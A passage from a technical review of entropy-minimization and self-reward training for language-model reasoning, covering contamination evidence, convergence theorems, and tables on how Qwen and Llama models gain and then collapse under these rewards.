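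RENT and Intuitor both use GRPO, so if their implementations reuse each batch, clipping could cause some of their sharpening regardless of what the reward measures. EM-RL takes its baseline from RLOO, which stayed flat with random rewards, and EM-FT uses no reward. EM-FT and EM-RL produced similar gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which suggests that clipping is not the main cause of the improvement from entropy training.

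### What do the opposite results imply?

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 24 points when it was trained to maximize entropy, so a gain of about that size from entropy minimization does not show that greater certainty was responsible. This undermines a common argument for entropy minimization, that a model's confident answers must have been more reliable because its score rose as it became more certain.

The two objectives may share a side effect. An untrained Qwen2.5-Math model scores much lower under a poor prompt, and almost any small update might disturb the behaviour that causes this. That could explain why placeholder text and random rewards also produce gains, even though neither contains information about the questions. It could also explain why Gao and colleagues found almost no gains when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which started at 77.0 per cent on MATH500 and so had no obvious fault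 to correct.

Correcting poor test behaviour doesn't explain all the gains. Low-temperature sampling improves Qwen2.5-Math-7B's results without a weight update, which shows that the model's more probable tokens lead to right answers more often. One-shot EM also reached a much higher peak than a better prompt did. Entropy minimization could therefore both correct poor test behaviour and concentrate probability on answers that are often right.

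To separate these effects, researchers could train copies of one model on the same questions, some to lower entropy, some to raise it and some to maximize a random reward. They would need to repeat each run with several seeds and compare the results with the original model's best score using a good prompt. If only the entropy-minimizing copies beat that score, the gain would come from lowering entropy specifically. The published experiments differ too much in model size, training questions and evaluation to provide this comparison.

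*Mirage or Method?* (2026) examines a wider set of surprising results, including those from training on one example and training with inaccurate rewards. It links them to how well a model matches its task, which also distinguishes Qwen from Llama here. Qwen's strength in mathematics gives weak training signals more existing ability to build on, but researchers have asked whether some of that strength comes from having seen the test questions during training.

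### Had the models seen the questions?

Qwen2.5's pretraining data came from a very large collection of web text that includes code repositories containing benchmark problems and their solutions. If a model has memorized a solution but produces it only some of the time, entropy minimization could make it produce that solution reliably. The model's confidence would be a good guide to correctness on that problem but might be a poor one on a new problem of the same kind.

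Researchers comparing Qwen and Llama tested whether the models were already familiar with MATH500 problems by giving them only the first 60 per cent of each problem's text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text word for word in about 55 per cent of cases and answered about 54 per cent of the incomplete problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were about 4 and 2 per cent. On problems compiled after Qwen2.5's release, Qwen completed none of the texts word for word, and its accuracy on the incomplete problems fell to about 2 per cent.

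This is strong evidence that the model had seen many of the MATH500 questions. It is weaker evidence that the model had seen the solutions, because a model that can recall the rest of a question can then try to solve it in the usual way. Even so, MATH500 is a poor test of whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B reasons better on unfamiliar problems, and a great many of the reported gains were measured with this model on this test.

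The same researchers then built RandomCalculation, a generator of arithmetic problems of any length and difficulty. Because the problems are new, the model can't have memorized their answers. Accurate rewards consistently improved performance on them, but noisy and incorrect rewards did not.

This supports the view that the gains from spurious rewards depend on something particular to the familiar benchmarks. It doesn't show whether the same is true of certainty rewards, which are neither accurate nor random. A certainty reward could help on new arithmetic problems if the model's confident calculations are correct more often than its uncertain ones. Contamination also may not be the only reason for the different result, because multi-step arithmetic, unlike the benchmarks, requires a long series of simple operations and little choice of method.

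Contamination is also unlikely to explain all the gains from entropy training. Training with Intuitor improved Qwen2.5-3B's predictions of short Python functions' outputs more than training on correct answers did. Both versions started from the same pretrained model, so any advantage from familiar questions was available to both. Contamination could still explain why that advantage became easier to use.

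*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, a 2026 version of the one-shot work, addresses the problem of familiar test questions most directly. It tests a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on strictly decontaminated data. Training on one unlabelled question for about ten gradient steps still improved the model's performance in mathematics, logic and coding. If the decontamination worked, these improvements can't have come from memorized test answers.

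The paper's abstract reports substantial gains but gives no scores, so the abstract alone doesn't show how they compare with the 25.8 points reported for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. A much smaller gain on the clean model would suggest that familiarity with the test questions contributed a large part of the earlier result. A similar gain would make this unlikely, though the two models would also differ in how much mathematics they had learned.

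Even after decontamination, formatting or a weak baseline could explain the gains. Like other base models, the new one may omit the answer box or keep writing after finishing the problem. Attributing the gains to better reasoning would still require a few-shot baseline and a count of correct answers in any format. The claim in the abstract is narrower. It describes entropy minimization as mainly reshaping the model's distribution, making probable tokens more likely and improbable ones less likely, and not as learning in the conventional sense.

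## What does the training converge to, and when is that the right answer?

If entropy minimization ran to completion, the model would always give the same response to a given question. Whether that response is correct depends mostly on which responses the model favoured before training. A short calculation identifies the response for EM-RL, and several papers have analysed related kinds of training.

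### A calculation for EM-RL

Agarwal and colleagues use EM-RL-sequence to maximize the average of log π(y), minus β times KL(π‖π_ref). Writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

J(π) = (1 − β) E[log π(y)] + β E[log π_ref(y)]

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the original model and E is the average over responses sampled from π. (The expansion printed in the paper gives the cross-entropy the opposite sign from the usual convention.)

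When β is below 1, the first term increases as entropy falls, reaching its maximum of zero when one response has all the probability. The second term is highest when that response is the original model's most likely one. J is therefore highest when the model always gives that response. At β = 1 only the second term remains, and the result is the same.

When β is above 1, the first term changes sign and favours high entropy. The maximum is then

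π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β−1))

Karan and Du sample from this power distribution. Its exponent is 2 when β = 2, and their exponent of 4 corresponds to β = 4/3.

Agarwal and colleagues used a β of 0.001, more than a thousand times too small to stop the model from collapsing onto one response. If the original model gives three responses with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, J starts at −1.03. It rises to −0.0007 if the model always gives the first response and to −0.0012 if it always gives the second. Settling on one response therefore raises J substantially, but which response it is makes almost no difference.

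The starting point therefore matters more than the penalty. If training could adjust each response's probability separately and compute exact updates, the response that was most probable at the start would remain so. In practice, each update is estimated from four samples per question, so chance can make another response the most probable. Once a response has nearly all the probability, moving a little of it to other responses lowers J, so training tends to keep it where it is.

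Stopping training early, after 100 steps, limits the sharpening in these experiments. The reported scores therefore come from a model that has not reached the optimum, and a model at the optimum could score much worse.

### What if the reward stays fixed?

EM-RL scores each response with the current model, so the reward changes as the model becomes more certain. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) analyses a version that always uses log-probabilities from the original model, π_ref. The optimum of that version is π_ref raised to the power 1 + 1/β, so every response keeps some probability for any positive β.

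Repeating their calculation shows how the two versions are related. Suppose that after training reaches this optimum, the new model is used to score responses and training is repeated with the same penalty for departing from the original model. An exponent of a then becomes 1 + a/β. With β = 2, the exponent goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and approaches 2. With β = 0.5, it goes from 1 to 3, 7 and 15, and keeps growing. Greater certainty raises the reward for certainty, and the penalty keeps the exponent from growing without limit only if β is above 1.

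At a β of 0.001 the distinction hardly matters, because even the fixed reward gives an exponent of 1,001.

### The most likely response may be very short

Summed log-probabilities penalize length, which also affects the optimum. A 500-token solution averaging −0.2 nats per token has a log-probability of −100. A 20-token reply averaging −2 nats per token has a log-probability of −40, so it is e⁶⁰ times as likely, even though its tokens are much less likely on average. The most likely response to a mathematics problem could therefore be one with hardly any reasoning.

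*PowerFlow* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in models trained to match the power distribution. When the reward was the original model's log-probability, response length collapsed almost immediately. Averaging the log-probability over the tokens helped at first, but accuracy later fell as the model filled its responses with repetitive text.

Power sampling targets the same distribution and does improve accuracy. The sampler rewrites each response only a limited number of times, which may keep it from reaching the very short ones. If so, power sampling works partly because it stops before it converges.

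Chen and colleagues correct for length by multiplying each response's weight by a factor that depends only on its token count. Responses of equal length keep their ranking. In a trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the correction reversed the order of about 9 per cent of the pairs they compared.

### When does sharpening raise accuracy?

Tomihari and Sato show that the gain in accuracy depends on the covariance between correctness and the original model's log-probability. If α is the exponent of the power distribution, the relationship for a single question is

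d(accuracy)/dα = Cov(correctness, log π_ref(y))

The covariance is positive when correct responses have higher log-probabilities, on average, than incorrect ones. It must be computed over responses from the sharpened distribution, so it can change sign as α increases.

For example, suppose a model gives one wrong response with a probability of 0.30, the right response with a probability of 0.25, and nine other wrong responses with a probability of 0.05 each. Sharpening first shifts probability from the nine unlikely responses to the two most likely ones, so the right response becomes more likely. Later it shifts probability from the right response to the leading wrong one.

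| Exponent α | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25 |
| 2 | 36 |
| 4 | 32 |
| 10 | 14 |
| no limit | 0 |

Accuracy on a single question can therefore rise and then fall, even though the model's ranking of responses by probability never changes. An early gain shows only that correct responses are more likely than the average wrong one, and the most likely response may still be wrong.

### How many samples does sharpening need?

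Huang and colleagues ask how hard it is to find the most likely response by sampling. They call a model (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of questions, it gives the base model's most likely response with probability at least 1 − δ. Any δ below one half is enough for greedy decoding to return that response on those questions. If a complete response has probability above one half, each of its tokens does too, given the tokens before it, so greedy decoding picks every one.

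The number of samples depends on a coverage coefficient, which is the average over questions of

1 / π_base(most likely response)

If the most likely response has a probability of 0.5 on the easier half of the questions and 0.001 on the difficult half, the coefficient is (2 + 1,000)/2, or 501, and almost all of it comes from the difficult half.

Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound for methods that sample the same number of responses to every question and learn only from those responses and their probabilities. In the worst case, the number of samples must grow in proportion to the coverage coefficient and, apart from a logarithmic factor, to 1/ε², where ε is the fraction of questions on which sharpening may fail. Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many samples. A simple method that samples many responses to each question, keeps the most probable one and fine-tunes the model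 on the results comes close to this bound. A variant that samples more responses to some questions than to others is not subject to the bound, and the number of samples it needs grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

Huang and colleagues' guarantee for a reinforcement-learning method also requires a margin between the most likely response and the runner-up. If the two responses have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.39, their rewards are almost equal, and training must be very precise to separate them. The number of samples in the guarantee grows with the inverse square of the relative margin, so this pair needs about 1,500 times as many samples as a pair at 0.40 and 0.20. Huang and colleagues are unsure whether the dependence has to be this strong. Picking the best response from a batch doesn't require this margin, because any difference in probability is enough to rank two responses.

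Reinforcement learning may have an advantage when even the most likely response is rare, because it can explore deliberately instead of relying on the base model to produce that response. However, the proof then requires the family of models to have additional structure.

For long responses, the strict theory requires an enormous number of samples. A most likely response with a log-probability of −40 would appear about once in 2 × 10¹⁷ samples. Huang and colleagues also analyse a relaxed goal, which accepts responses that are nearly as likely as the best one. This is closer to practice, where training can improve a model without ever sampling its most likely response.

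They also tested the idea on seven models and six tasks. Sampling 50 responses and keeping the one with the highest log-probability often beat greedy decoding. For some model-task pairs, they fine-tuned the model on the selected responses and again found a significant improvement. These experiments support the assumption that likely responses tend to be good. The proofs don't address that assumption, because they measure success by whether the model reaches its most likely response, right or wrong.

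### A theorem for majority voting

The clearest result about convergence concerns rewards for the most common final answer, as in TTRL. Let p be the share of a model's responses to a question that give this answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* considers an update that maximizes the reward minus β times the divergence from the current model. A complete update changes the share to

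p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, each update multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e, or about 2.72. If that answer starts with a probability of 40 per cent, it rises to 64 per cent after one update, 83 after two and 93 after three. The formula contains no term for correctness, so a wrong answer rises as quickly as a right one.

By the theorem, p converges to 1. The responses that give the winning answer keep the relative probabilities they had under the original model. Voting can therefore preserve different lines of reasoning, whereas the optimum of EM-RL-sequence has only one response.

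Majority voting and EM-RL-sequence can also favour different answers. Suppose ten differently worded responses reach the right answer, each with a probability of 0.06, one response reaches a wrong answer with a probability of 0.10, and every other response has a probability below 0.06. Majority voting converges to the right answer, which has a total probability of 0.60, but EM-RL-sequence has its optimum at the wrong response because that is the most likely single response.

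The theorem assumes that the most common answer stays the same throughout training and that p rises with every update. The main text's version of the second assumption is too weak, because p could rise from 40 to 45 per cent, then by half the previous increase each time, and never exceed 50. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger version, in which every update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the complete update's result.

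The proof also measures each update's divergence from the current model, so the reference moves during training. If the reference were fixed at the original model, the answer's share in the example would stop at 64 per cent. The choice of reference makes almost no difference for the small penalties used in practice. With β = 0.005, the share could come extremely close to 1 even with a fixed reference.

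Chen and colleagues prove a similar theorem without assuming that the sampled majority stays the same. For every vote that a less common answer wins, there is a more probable vote with the two answers' counts exchanged, so the most common answer has the higher expected reward. But their proof uses only expected rewards and leaves out the chance variation between actual votes, which can be large. If a model gives one answer 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, the second wins a vote among eight responses about 29 per cent of the time, counting half of the ties as wins. Several such wins early in training could make the second answer the more common one.

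### Does the stated rate follow?

The theorem in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* gives a geometric rate, with each update multiplying the remaining share, 1 − p, by e^(−1/β), or 0.37 when β = 1. This rate holds only for complete updates, and only once p is close to 1. In the example, the first complete update multiplies the remaining share by 0.59, cutting it from 60 to 36 per cent.

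A real update goes only part of the way. If it covers a fraction η of the distance, the factor near the end of training is

1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β))

With β = 1 and η = 0.1, this is 0.94, so the final stage takes about 15 times as many updates as the stated rate implies. The appendix includes η and describes e^(−1/β) as the ideal case, but the theorem leaves out this condition.

The appendix also uses the end-of-training factor as an upper bound at every step, but the remaining share shrinks more slowly at first. The first update's factor, calculated with the smallest allowed η, can be used instead. It is a valid bound for all later updates because p never falls below its starting value. Under the appendix's assumptions, convergence is still geometric, but the guaranteed rate is slower.

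The researchers tested the theorem by training separately on each of four MATH500 problems, with 1,024 responses per step. The most common answer to each problem started with 7 to 15 per cent of the responses, remained the most common throughout, and reached 98.5 to 99.8 per cent after 50 steps. In the second half of training, the combined share of all other answers fell by an average of about 6 to 12 per cent per step.

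This supports convergence but not the stated rate. The paper's default settings have no KL penalty, and under the formula, as β approaches zero, a single update removes all answers except the majority one. If these runs used the default, the size of the actual updates must have determined how fast they converged. The test also makes a stable majority more likely than the paper's ordinary training does, because it uses 1,024 responses per question instead of eight.

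### Does the theorem extend to entropy and self-certainty?

The paper's appendix describes most intrinsic rewards as a cross-entropy between the model's distribution and another distribution, called the anchor. For the log-probability reward, the anchor puts all its weight on the token the model chose. For token-level entropy, the anchor is the model's own distribution, and for self-certainty it is the uniform distribution.

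The argument for convergence then relies on reward-confidence monotonicity, which requires that a more probable response receive a higher reward. Each update would widen the most probable response's lead in probability, which would preserve or increase its lead in reward. The paper presents this as a proof sketch and says a rigorous proof would need further conditions.

The property holds for a reward based on the probability of the whole response, but not for every entropy reward. It can fail when the reward averages over tokens, because a long response can be less probable than a short one and still have a higher per-token average. With token-level entropy, all single-token responses receive the same reward, however much their probabilities differ.

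Without a KL penalty, entropy minimization doesn't necessarily converge to the original model's most likely response. Any model that always gives the same response to a question has zero entropy and so gets the highest possible entropy reward, even if that response is wrong or is one character repeated to the length limit.

The theorem applies less directly to self-certainty. The appendix says that self-certainty requires separate analysis because a response's reward need not increase with its probability. It still argues that moving away from the uniform distribution favours peaked distributions. But self-certainty can grow without limit while two tokens remain almost equally likely, so the reward alone does not guarantee even convergence to a single response.

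### Training on one problem at a time

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 randomly chosen MATH500 problems to see what happens to individual answers. The reward was the average log-probability of the tokens in a response. Each run lasted 100 epochs, with eight responses per update.

Training usually strengthened the model's initial preference. In 22 of the 25 runs, it only made the model more certain of an answer that was already right or wrong. In the other three, the correctness of the greedy answer flipped, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. With so few problems, the share that flips could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

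The flips are compatible with sharpening because the greedy response may not be the most likely one. In the earlier example with tokens A and B, greedy decoding starts with A, although the most likely complete response starts with B. If the response starting with B is correct, sharpening whole responses can fix the greedy answer without adding anything new. In the two runs that ended with a right answer, the sampled response with the highest reward was usually correct even while the greedy answer was wrong. In the run that ended with a wrong answer, the highest-reward response alternated between right and wrong.

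A second experiment used six problems on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. The researchers again trained on each problem separately, then tested the model on two problems it had not seen in that run. Training strengthened the wrong answers to the six problems, yet the greedy answers to both test problems changed from wrong to right.

Both results can hold because the model uses the same parameters for every question. An update that makes it more certain of a wrong answer to one problem can also make it more certain of the answer it already favours on another, which may be right.

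The two test problems were especially favourable. They were the same two that had changed from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly, so the model was already close to answering them correctly. The experiment shows that training on a wrong answer can help on other problems, but not how often this happens. A fairer test would include problems on which the model's most certain response is wrong, where the same explanation predicts that training will do harm.

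The results also don't establish that greater certainty was the cause. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved on other problems after being trained to be *less* certain on one question, so a side effect such as better formatting could be responsible here too. Training on the same six problems with a random reward would help tell these explanations apart.

Another test in the paper shows that sharpening each question separately can't explain every result. The researchers sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 questions once, then made 1,024 updates with rewards based on those initial votes. The majority-voting reward reached its maximum of 1.0, which they take to confirm that training can reach the predicted optimum. But accuracy on AMC and two years of AIME problems fell to zero. If the model had only settled on the answer it initially gave most often to each test problem, it would still have solved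 every problem where that answer was right. The updates must also have damaged its responses to other questions, and a theorem that treats one question at a time doesn't cover that effect.

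## Why do the gains fade, and which models never get them?

A certainty objective can keep improving after accuracy has started to fall. When Gao and colleagues continued one-shot entropy minimization past its usual ten steps, the loss kept falling, but average accuracy on four mathematics tests peaked at about step 10 and then declined. They repeated the run with 16 random seeds, so a single unlucky run can't explain this pattern, which they call overconfidence. The timing varies with the model and the reward. Some models improve for much longer, and a few get worse from the start.

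### When does accuracy turn?

Step counts from different studies aren't directly comparable, because a step at a higher learning rate changes a model more. Gao and colleagues used a learning rate twenty times that of EM-RL, which helps explain why their peak came so early.

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues trained four models with GRPO on the MATH training problems, using self-certainty, average log-probability and negative token-level entropy as rewards. They tested the models every 20 steps. The table gives MATH500 scores in per cent, with greedy decoding.

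| Model | Reward | Step 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | self-certainty | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| | log-probability | 52.4 | collapsed | | | |
| | token entropy | 52.4 | 54.0 | collapsed | | |
| Qwen3-1.7B | self-certainty | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| | log-probability | 58.7 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| | token entropy | 58.7 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 72.2 | 70.2 |
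| Qwen3-4B | self-certainty | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| | log-probability | 59.1 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| | token entropy | 59.1 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | self-certainty | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
| | log-probability | 53.2 | 61.9 | 63.7 | 65.5 | 66.5 |
| | token entropy | 53.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 | 70.0 | 67.2 |

In the runs that collapsed, the gradients became extremely large and response length suddenly dropped.

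Zhang and colleagues report that scores usually peak before step 20. That fits Qwen2.5-3B, but four of the six Qwen3 runs had their best MATH500 score at step 40 or 60. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was still improving under two of the three rewards when the runs ended at step 80, so the table doesn't show whether it would also have declined eventually.

Training can raise a model's score on one test while lowering it on another. Under the token-entropy reward, Qwen3-4B rose from 59.1 to 78.8 on MATH500, but its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 50.0 to 61.5 at step 20 and then fell to 30.8. Qwen3-1.7B also finished higher on MATH500 and lower on AIME under this reward. The AIME changes involve only a few problems, but the response length limits, 3,072 tokens on MATH500 and 20,480 on AIME, may help explain the split.

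In one example, the untrained Qwen3-1.7B correctly worked out a product of eight sines in about 2,900 tokens, started checking the result by another method, and hit the shorter limit before giving a final answer. After 40 steps of training, it reached the same value in a short response and boxed it. Shorter responses therefore raise the MATH500 score even if the reasoning is no better, and they may lower the AIME score because harder problems need more work.

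*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports the longest runs, which trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 competition problems. With majority voting as the reward, the model at first scored at least as high on AIME and AMC as it did when trained on correct answers. Later, a growing share of responses agreed with the majority, but the reward became less accurate and test scores fell.

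To check whether poor settings were to blame, the researchers varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of responses per question for five intrinsic rewards. Nearly every setting led to a decline, though batch size and the number of responses greatly affected its timing. They then combined the most stable choices in one extended run, which collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data. Tuning can delay the decline considerably, but the researchers suspect that it can't prevent it altogether.

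Agarwal and colleagues reported that EM-FT and EM-RL converge on large datasets, unlike entropy maximization, which eventually collapses. But they stopped EM-RL after 100 steps and EM-FT after 40, well before the point where the longer run collapsed. Their results show that entropy minimization can be stable for that long, but not whether it would have stayed stable with more training.

### How the outputs fail

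The rewards also fail in different ways. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* compares five of them on the same model and data, with settings tuned separately for each reward.

| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | slow decline, with no collapse in the first pass through the data |
| Majority voting | slow decline, with no collapse in the first pass through the data |
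| Probability of the whole response | very short answers |
| Average log-probability | repetitive text |
| Average negative token entropy | repetitive text |

Using the probability of a whole response as the reward penalizes length more harshly than using its logarithm. Suppose four responses have log-probabilities of −40, −50, −60 and −70. With the log-probabilities as rewards, GRPO would give them advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. But the first response is about 22,000 times as probable as the second, so with the raw probabilities as rewards, the advantages are about 1.73 for the first and −0.58 for each of the others. Only the most probable response gains, and that is often the shortest.

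The researchers suggest that averaging the log-probability over the tokens would reduce this bias towards short answers. But average log-probability is one of the two rewards that led to repetition.

Performance under self-certainty may decline slowly because this reward favors distance from a uniform distribution and puts less direct pressure on the probability of the chosen text. Majority voting scores only final answers, so it doesn't directly reward changes in wording. Neither property guarantees stability on other models. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, self-certainty was the only reward under which Qwen2.5-3B lasted for 80 steps, but it gave both Qwen3 models their lowest final MATH500 scores.

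### The loss of "wait" and "but"

A model can also get worse without producing obviously broken text. Zhang and colleagues counted 14 "transitional words", including "wait", "but", "however", "maybe", "check" and "alternatively", in responses to MATH500 problems. These words often introduce a doubt or a new approach. Their frequency changed as follows during training on self-certainty.

| Training steps | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
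|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 0.053 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| 40 | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 60 | 0.038 | 0.044 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 80 | 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

For Qwen3-1.7B, the frequency fell from about one word in 19 to one in 29.

Entropy minimization tends to remove such words because they usually appear where the model is uncertain how to continue. Suppose the next word is "so" with probability 0.6, "wait" with 0.25 and "but" with 0.15. The entropy is 0.94 nats, and a gradient step to reduce it raises only the logits of words with a probability above e^(−0.94), or 0.39. "So" gains probability, and the other two lose it. A certainty reward can have the same effect. If "wait" opens a line of reasoning with more uncertain choices, responses that contain it will tend to score lower, and training will make them rarer.

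Zhang and colleagues argue that using fewer words that express doubt helps the models at first and harms them later. Before training, the models often kept rechecking a correct answer until they reached the length limit, so using slightly fewer of these words let them finish. When the words became rarer still, the models settled on their first attempt even when it was wrong.

A problem that asks for the remainder when a polynomial is divided by x² − 1 illustrates how the gains can fade. Before training on token entropy, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, but spent the rest of its response on how to present it. At step 40 of training, it gave the correct answer concisely. At step 80, it used a quicker method and collected the right terms, but added 5, 7, −12, −8 and −5 to get −5 instead of −13. It boxed the wrong answer without checking it.

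The timing only partly supports the idea that losing these words causes the decline. In Qwen3-1.7B, the words became steadily rarer while MATH500 accuracy fell from 62.1 per cent at step 20 to 53.2 at step 80. But in Qwen3-4B, their frequency hardly changed after step 20, while accuracy fell from 57.1 to 52.2 on MATH500 and from 53.8 to 38.5 on AIME. Qwen2.5-3B rarely used the words even before training. Its accuracy fell by almost 13 points after step 20, while their frequency fell only from 0.004 to 0.003.

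The loss of these words therefore accompanies the decline in some models but can't be its general cause, though it may contribute in models that rely on rechecking. A more direct test would be to take a model after 80 steps and make it write "wait" at uncertain points during decoding. The missing words would be part of the cause if accuracy recovered, and a symptom of other damage if it didn't.

### Models and tasks with little to gain

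Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct barely benefits from entropy minimization, even early in training. Agarwal and colleagues trained it the same way as Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got these results, in per cent.

| Training | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | Minerva | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 18.1 | 1.0 | 22.4 | 15.7 |
| RLOO with correct answers | 52.0 | 25.3 | 3.3 | 26.8 | 20.7 |
| EM-FT | 42.2 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
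| EM-RL-token | 41.0 | 18.1 | 5.6 | 19.1 | 15.6 |
| EM-RL-sequence | 41.6 | 18.1 | 7.8 | 18.4 | 16.6 |

After training on correct answers with RLOO, the model solved 57 more MATH500 problems, compared with two to eight more after entropy minimization. All three forms of entropy minimization also lowered its Minerva score. The RLOO result shows that the model could have improved with the same questions and number of samples. It seems to lack a measure of certainty that identifies its better responses.

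Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama starts with fewer useful reasoning behaviours than Qwen, which makes its confidence unreliable and the entropy reward inaccurate. This is plausible, but their results table doesn't compare Llama's confidence in right and wrong responses to the same question, which would be the most direct evidence for it.

A Qwen model can also fail to benefit. When Agarwal and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on predicting a person's value judgements, entropy minimization left its accuracy at about 66 per cent. They attribute this to broad assumptions about values that the model acquired in pretraining. A person's answer may differ from the typical one, and making the model more certain of the typical answer doesn't help it predict that person's answer.

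The score may also have stayed flat because the model already gave its preferred answer almost every time. When a task has only a few possible answers, sharpening makes the model give its preferred answer more consistently but doesn't usually change which answer that is. Accuracy would then stay the same however well the model's confidence tracked correctness. A comparison with training on labelled examples would show whether this model could learn more about the task.

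Models that have already been post-trained can lose accuracy from the start. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on self-certainty, its MATH500 score fell from 63.6 to 62.1 by step 20 and to 49.6 by step 80. With average log-probability as the reward, the score fell to 57.9 by step 20.

The order of training matters too. Gao and colleagues found that entropy minimization after reinforcement learning steadily lowered average mathematics accuracy, while reinforcement learning after entropy minimization consistently raised it. They suggest that entropy minimization locks in the narrow range of outputs produced by reinforcement learning. Entropy minimization doesn't harm all trained models, though. RENT improved several instruct models, mostly by training them on the test questions.

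### Starting entropy, knowledge or reliable confidence?

Zhang and colleagues propose that a model's entropy before training determines whether it gains. To test this, they blended the parameters of a base model with those of its instruct version:

θ = r θ_instruct + (1 − r) θ_base

They then trained each blend on self-certainty.

| Share of instruct model, r | Starting entropy | Result of training |
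|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.812 | clear gain |
| 0.05 | 0.828 | clear gain |
| 0.10 | 0.709 | clear gain |
| 0.15 | 0.489 | clear gain |
| 0.20 | 0.436 | little or no gain |
| 1 | 0.377 | little or no gain |

The models with higher starting entropy gained and those with lower entropy didn't. But the entropies on either side of the boundary, 0.489 and 0.436, differ by much less than those of the models that gained, which ranged from 0.489 to 0.828. Blending also changes more than entropy. A model with a 20 per cent share of the instruct parameters may already finish its responses and box its answers, which would leave less for training to fix. A cleaner test would multiply a base model's logits by a constant greater than 1, which lowers its entropy without changing the ranking of tokens, and then train it in the same way.

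The division between base and instruct models is also not entirely clear. Zhang and colleagues describe their Qwen3 models as base models, but these had probably already received extensive further training. Before entropy minimization, their Qwen3-4B scored 50.0 per cent on the 2025 AIME and wrote long responses full of rechecking, whereas Qwen3-4B-Base scored only 13.3 per cent with greedy decoding in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. If the Qwen3 models had received such training, their gains on MATH500 show that models other than base models can benefit, at least when their responses exceed the test's length limit.

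Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the continued rise of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to its knowledge of mathematics. They argue that a model with intensive mathematical training can still reason well when it writes fewer words expressing doubt. But this model started at 26.5 per cent on GSM8K, far below the 64.9 per cent of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B, and reached 74.2 per cent after 20 steps of self-certainty training. Such a large, rapid gain on grade-school problems looks more like a correction of its test behaviour than an effect of deep knowledge. The same model also improves greatly when trained to be less certain, so its long rise is poor evidence for any explanation based on certainty.

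A model's initial ability doesn't predict well how entropy minimization will affect it. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B began with similar MATH500 scores, but one-shot entropy minimization lowered Llama's score and greatly raised Qwen's.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* emphasizes whether a model's confidence tracks correctness. This explanation has the best theoretical support, because the covariance between correctness and log-probability determines whether sharpening the model's output distribution raises accuracy. That covariance can change sign as sharpening continues, which could explain why accuracy rises and then falls.

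This explanation is often circular because researchers infer that a model's confidence is unreliable from its failure to improve. They could avoid this by measuring, before training, how confidence relates to correctness. For each question, they would sample many responses and compare the log-probabilities of the right and wrong ones. They would then check whether the difference predicts the gain across models.

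The explanations are compatible if they describe different parts of the process. A model's starting entropy limits how much sharpening can change its outputs, and how closely its confidence tracks correctness determines whether the change improves them. Knowledge of the subject may be one reason confidence tracks correctness closely. Correcting faulty formatting and shortening overlong responses adds gains that have little to do with any of these factors, and this probably accounts for some of the differences between Qwen and Llama.

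### How training on one problem affects others

Theories that treat each question on its own explain only part of the collapse. They don't predict that accuracy will fall towards zero, or that different questions will end up with the same answer, as happens in extreme cases of majority-vote training.

Two papers from 2026 look for the missing part of the explanation in the parameters that questions share. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies training with correct answers, where a model can also concentrate on a few kinds of response and suppress valid alternatives. The paper attributes this partly to the finite number of responses in each update, which favours whatever the model happens to sample. An update on one question can then carry this bias to related questions. Labels therefore don't remove the risk, although they prevent the algorithm from rewarding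 a wrong answer merely because the model gives it often.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, analyses what happens when many questions interact in this way under majority voting. The paper starts with a simplified model in which each of N questions has two possible answers, + and −. The logit for answering + to question i is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

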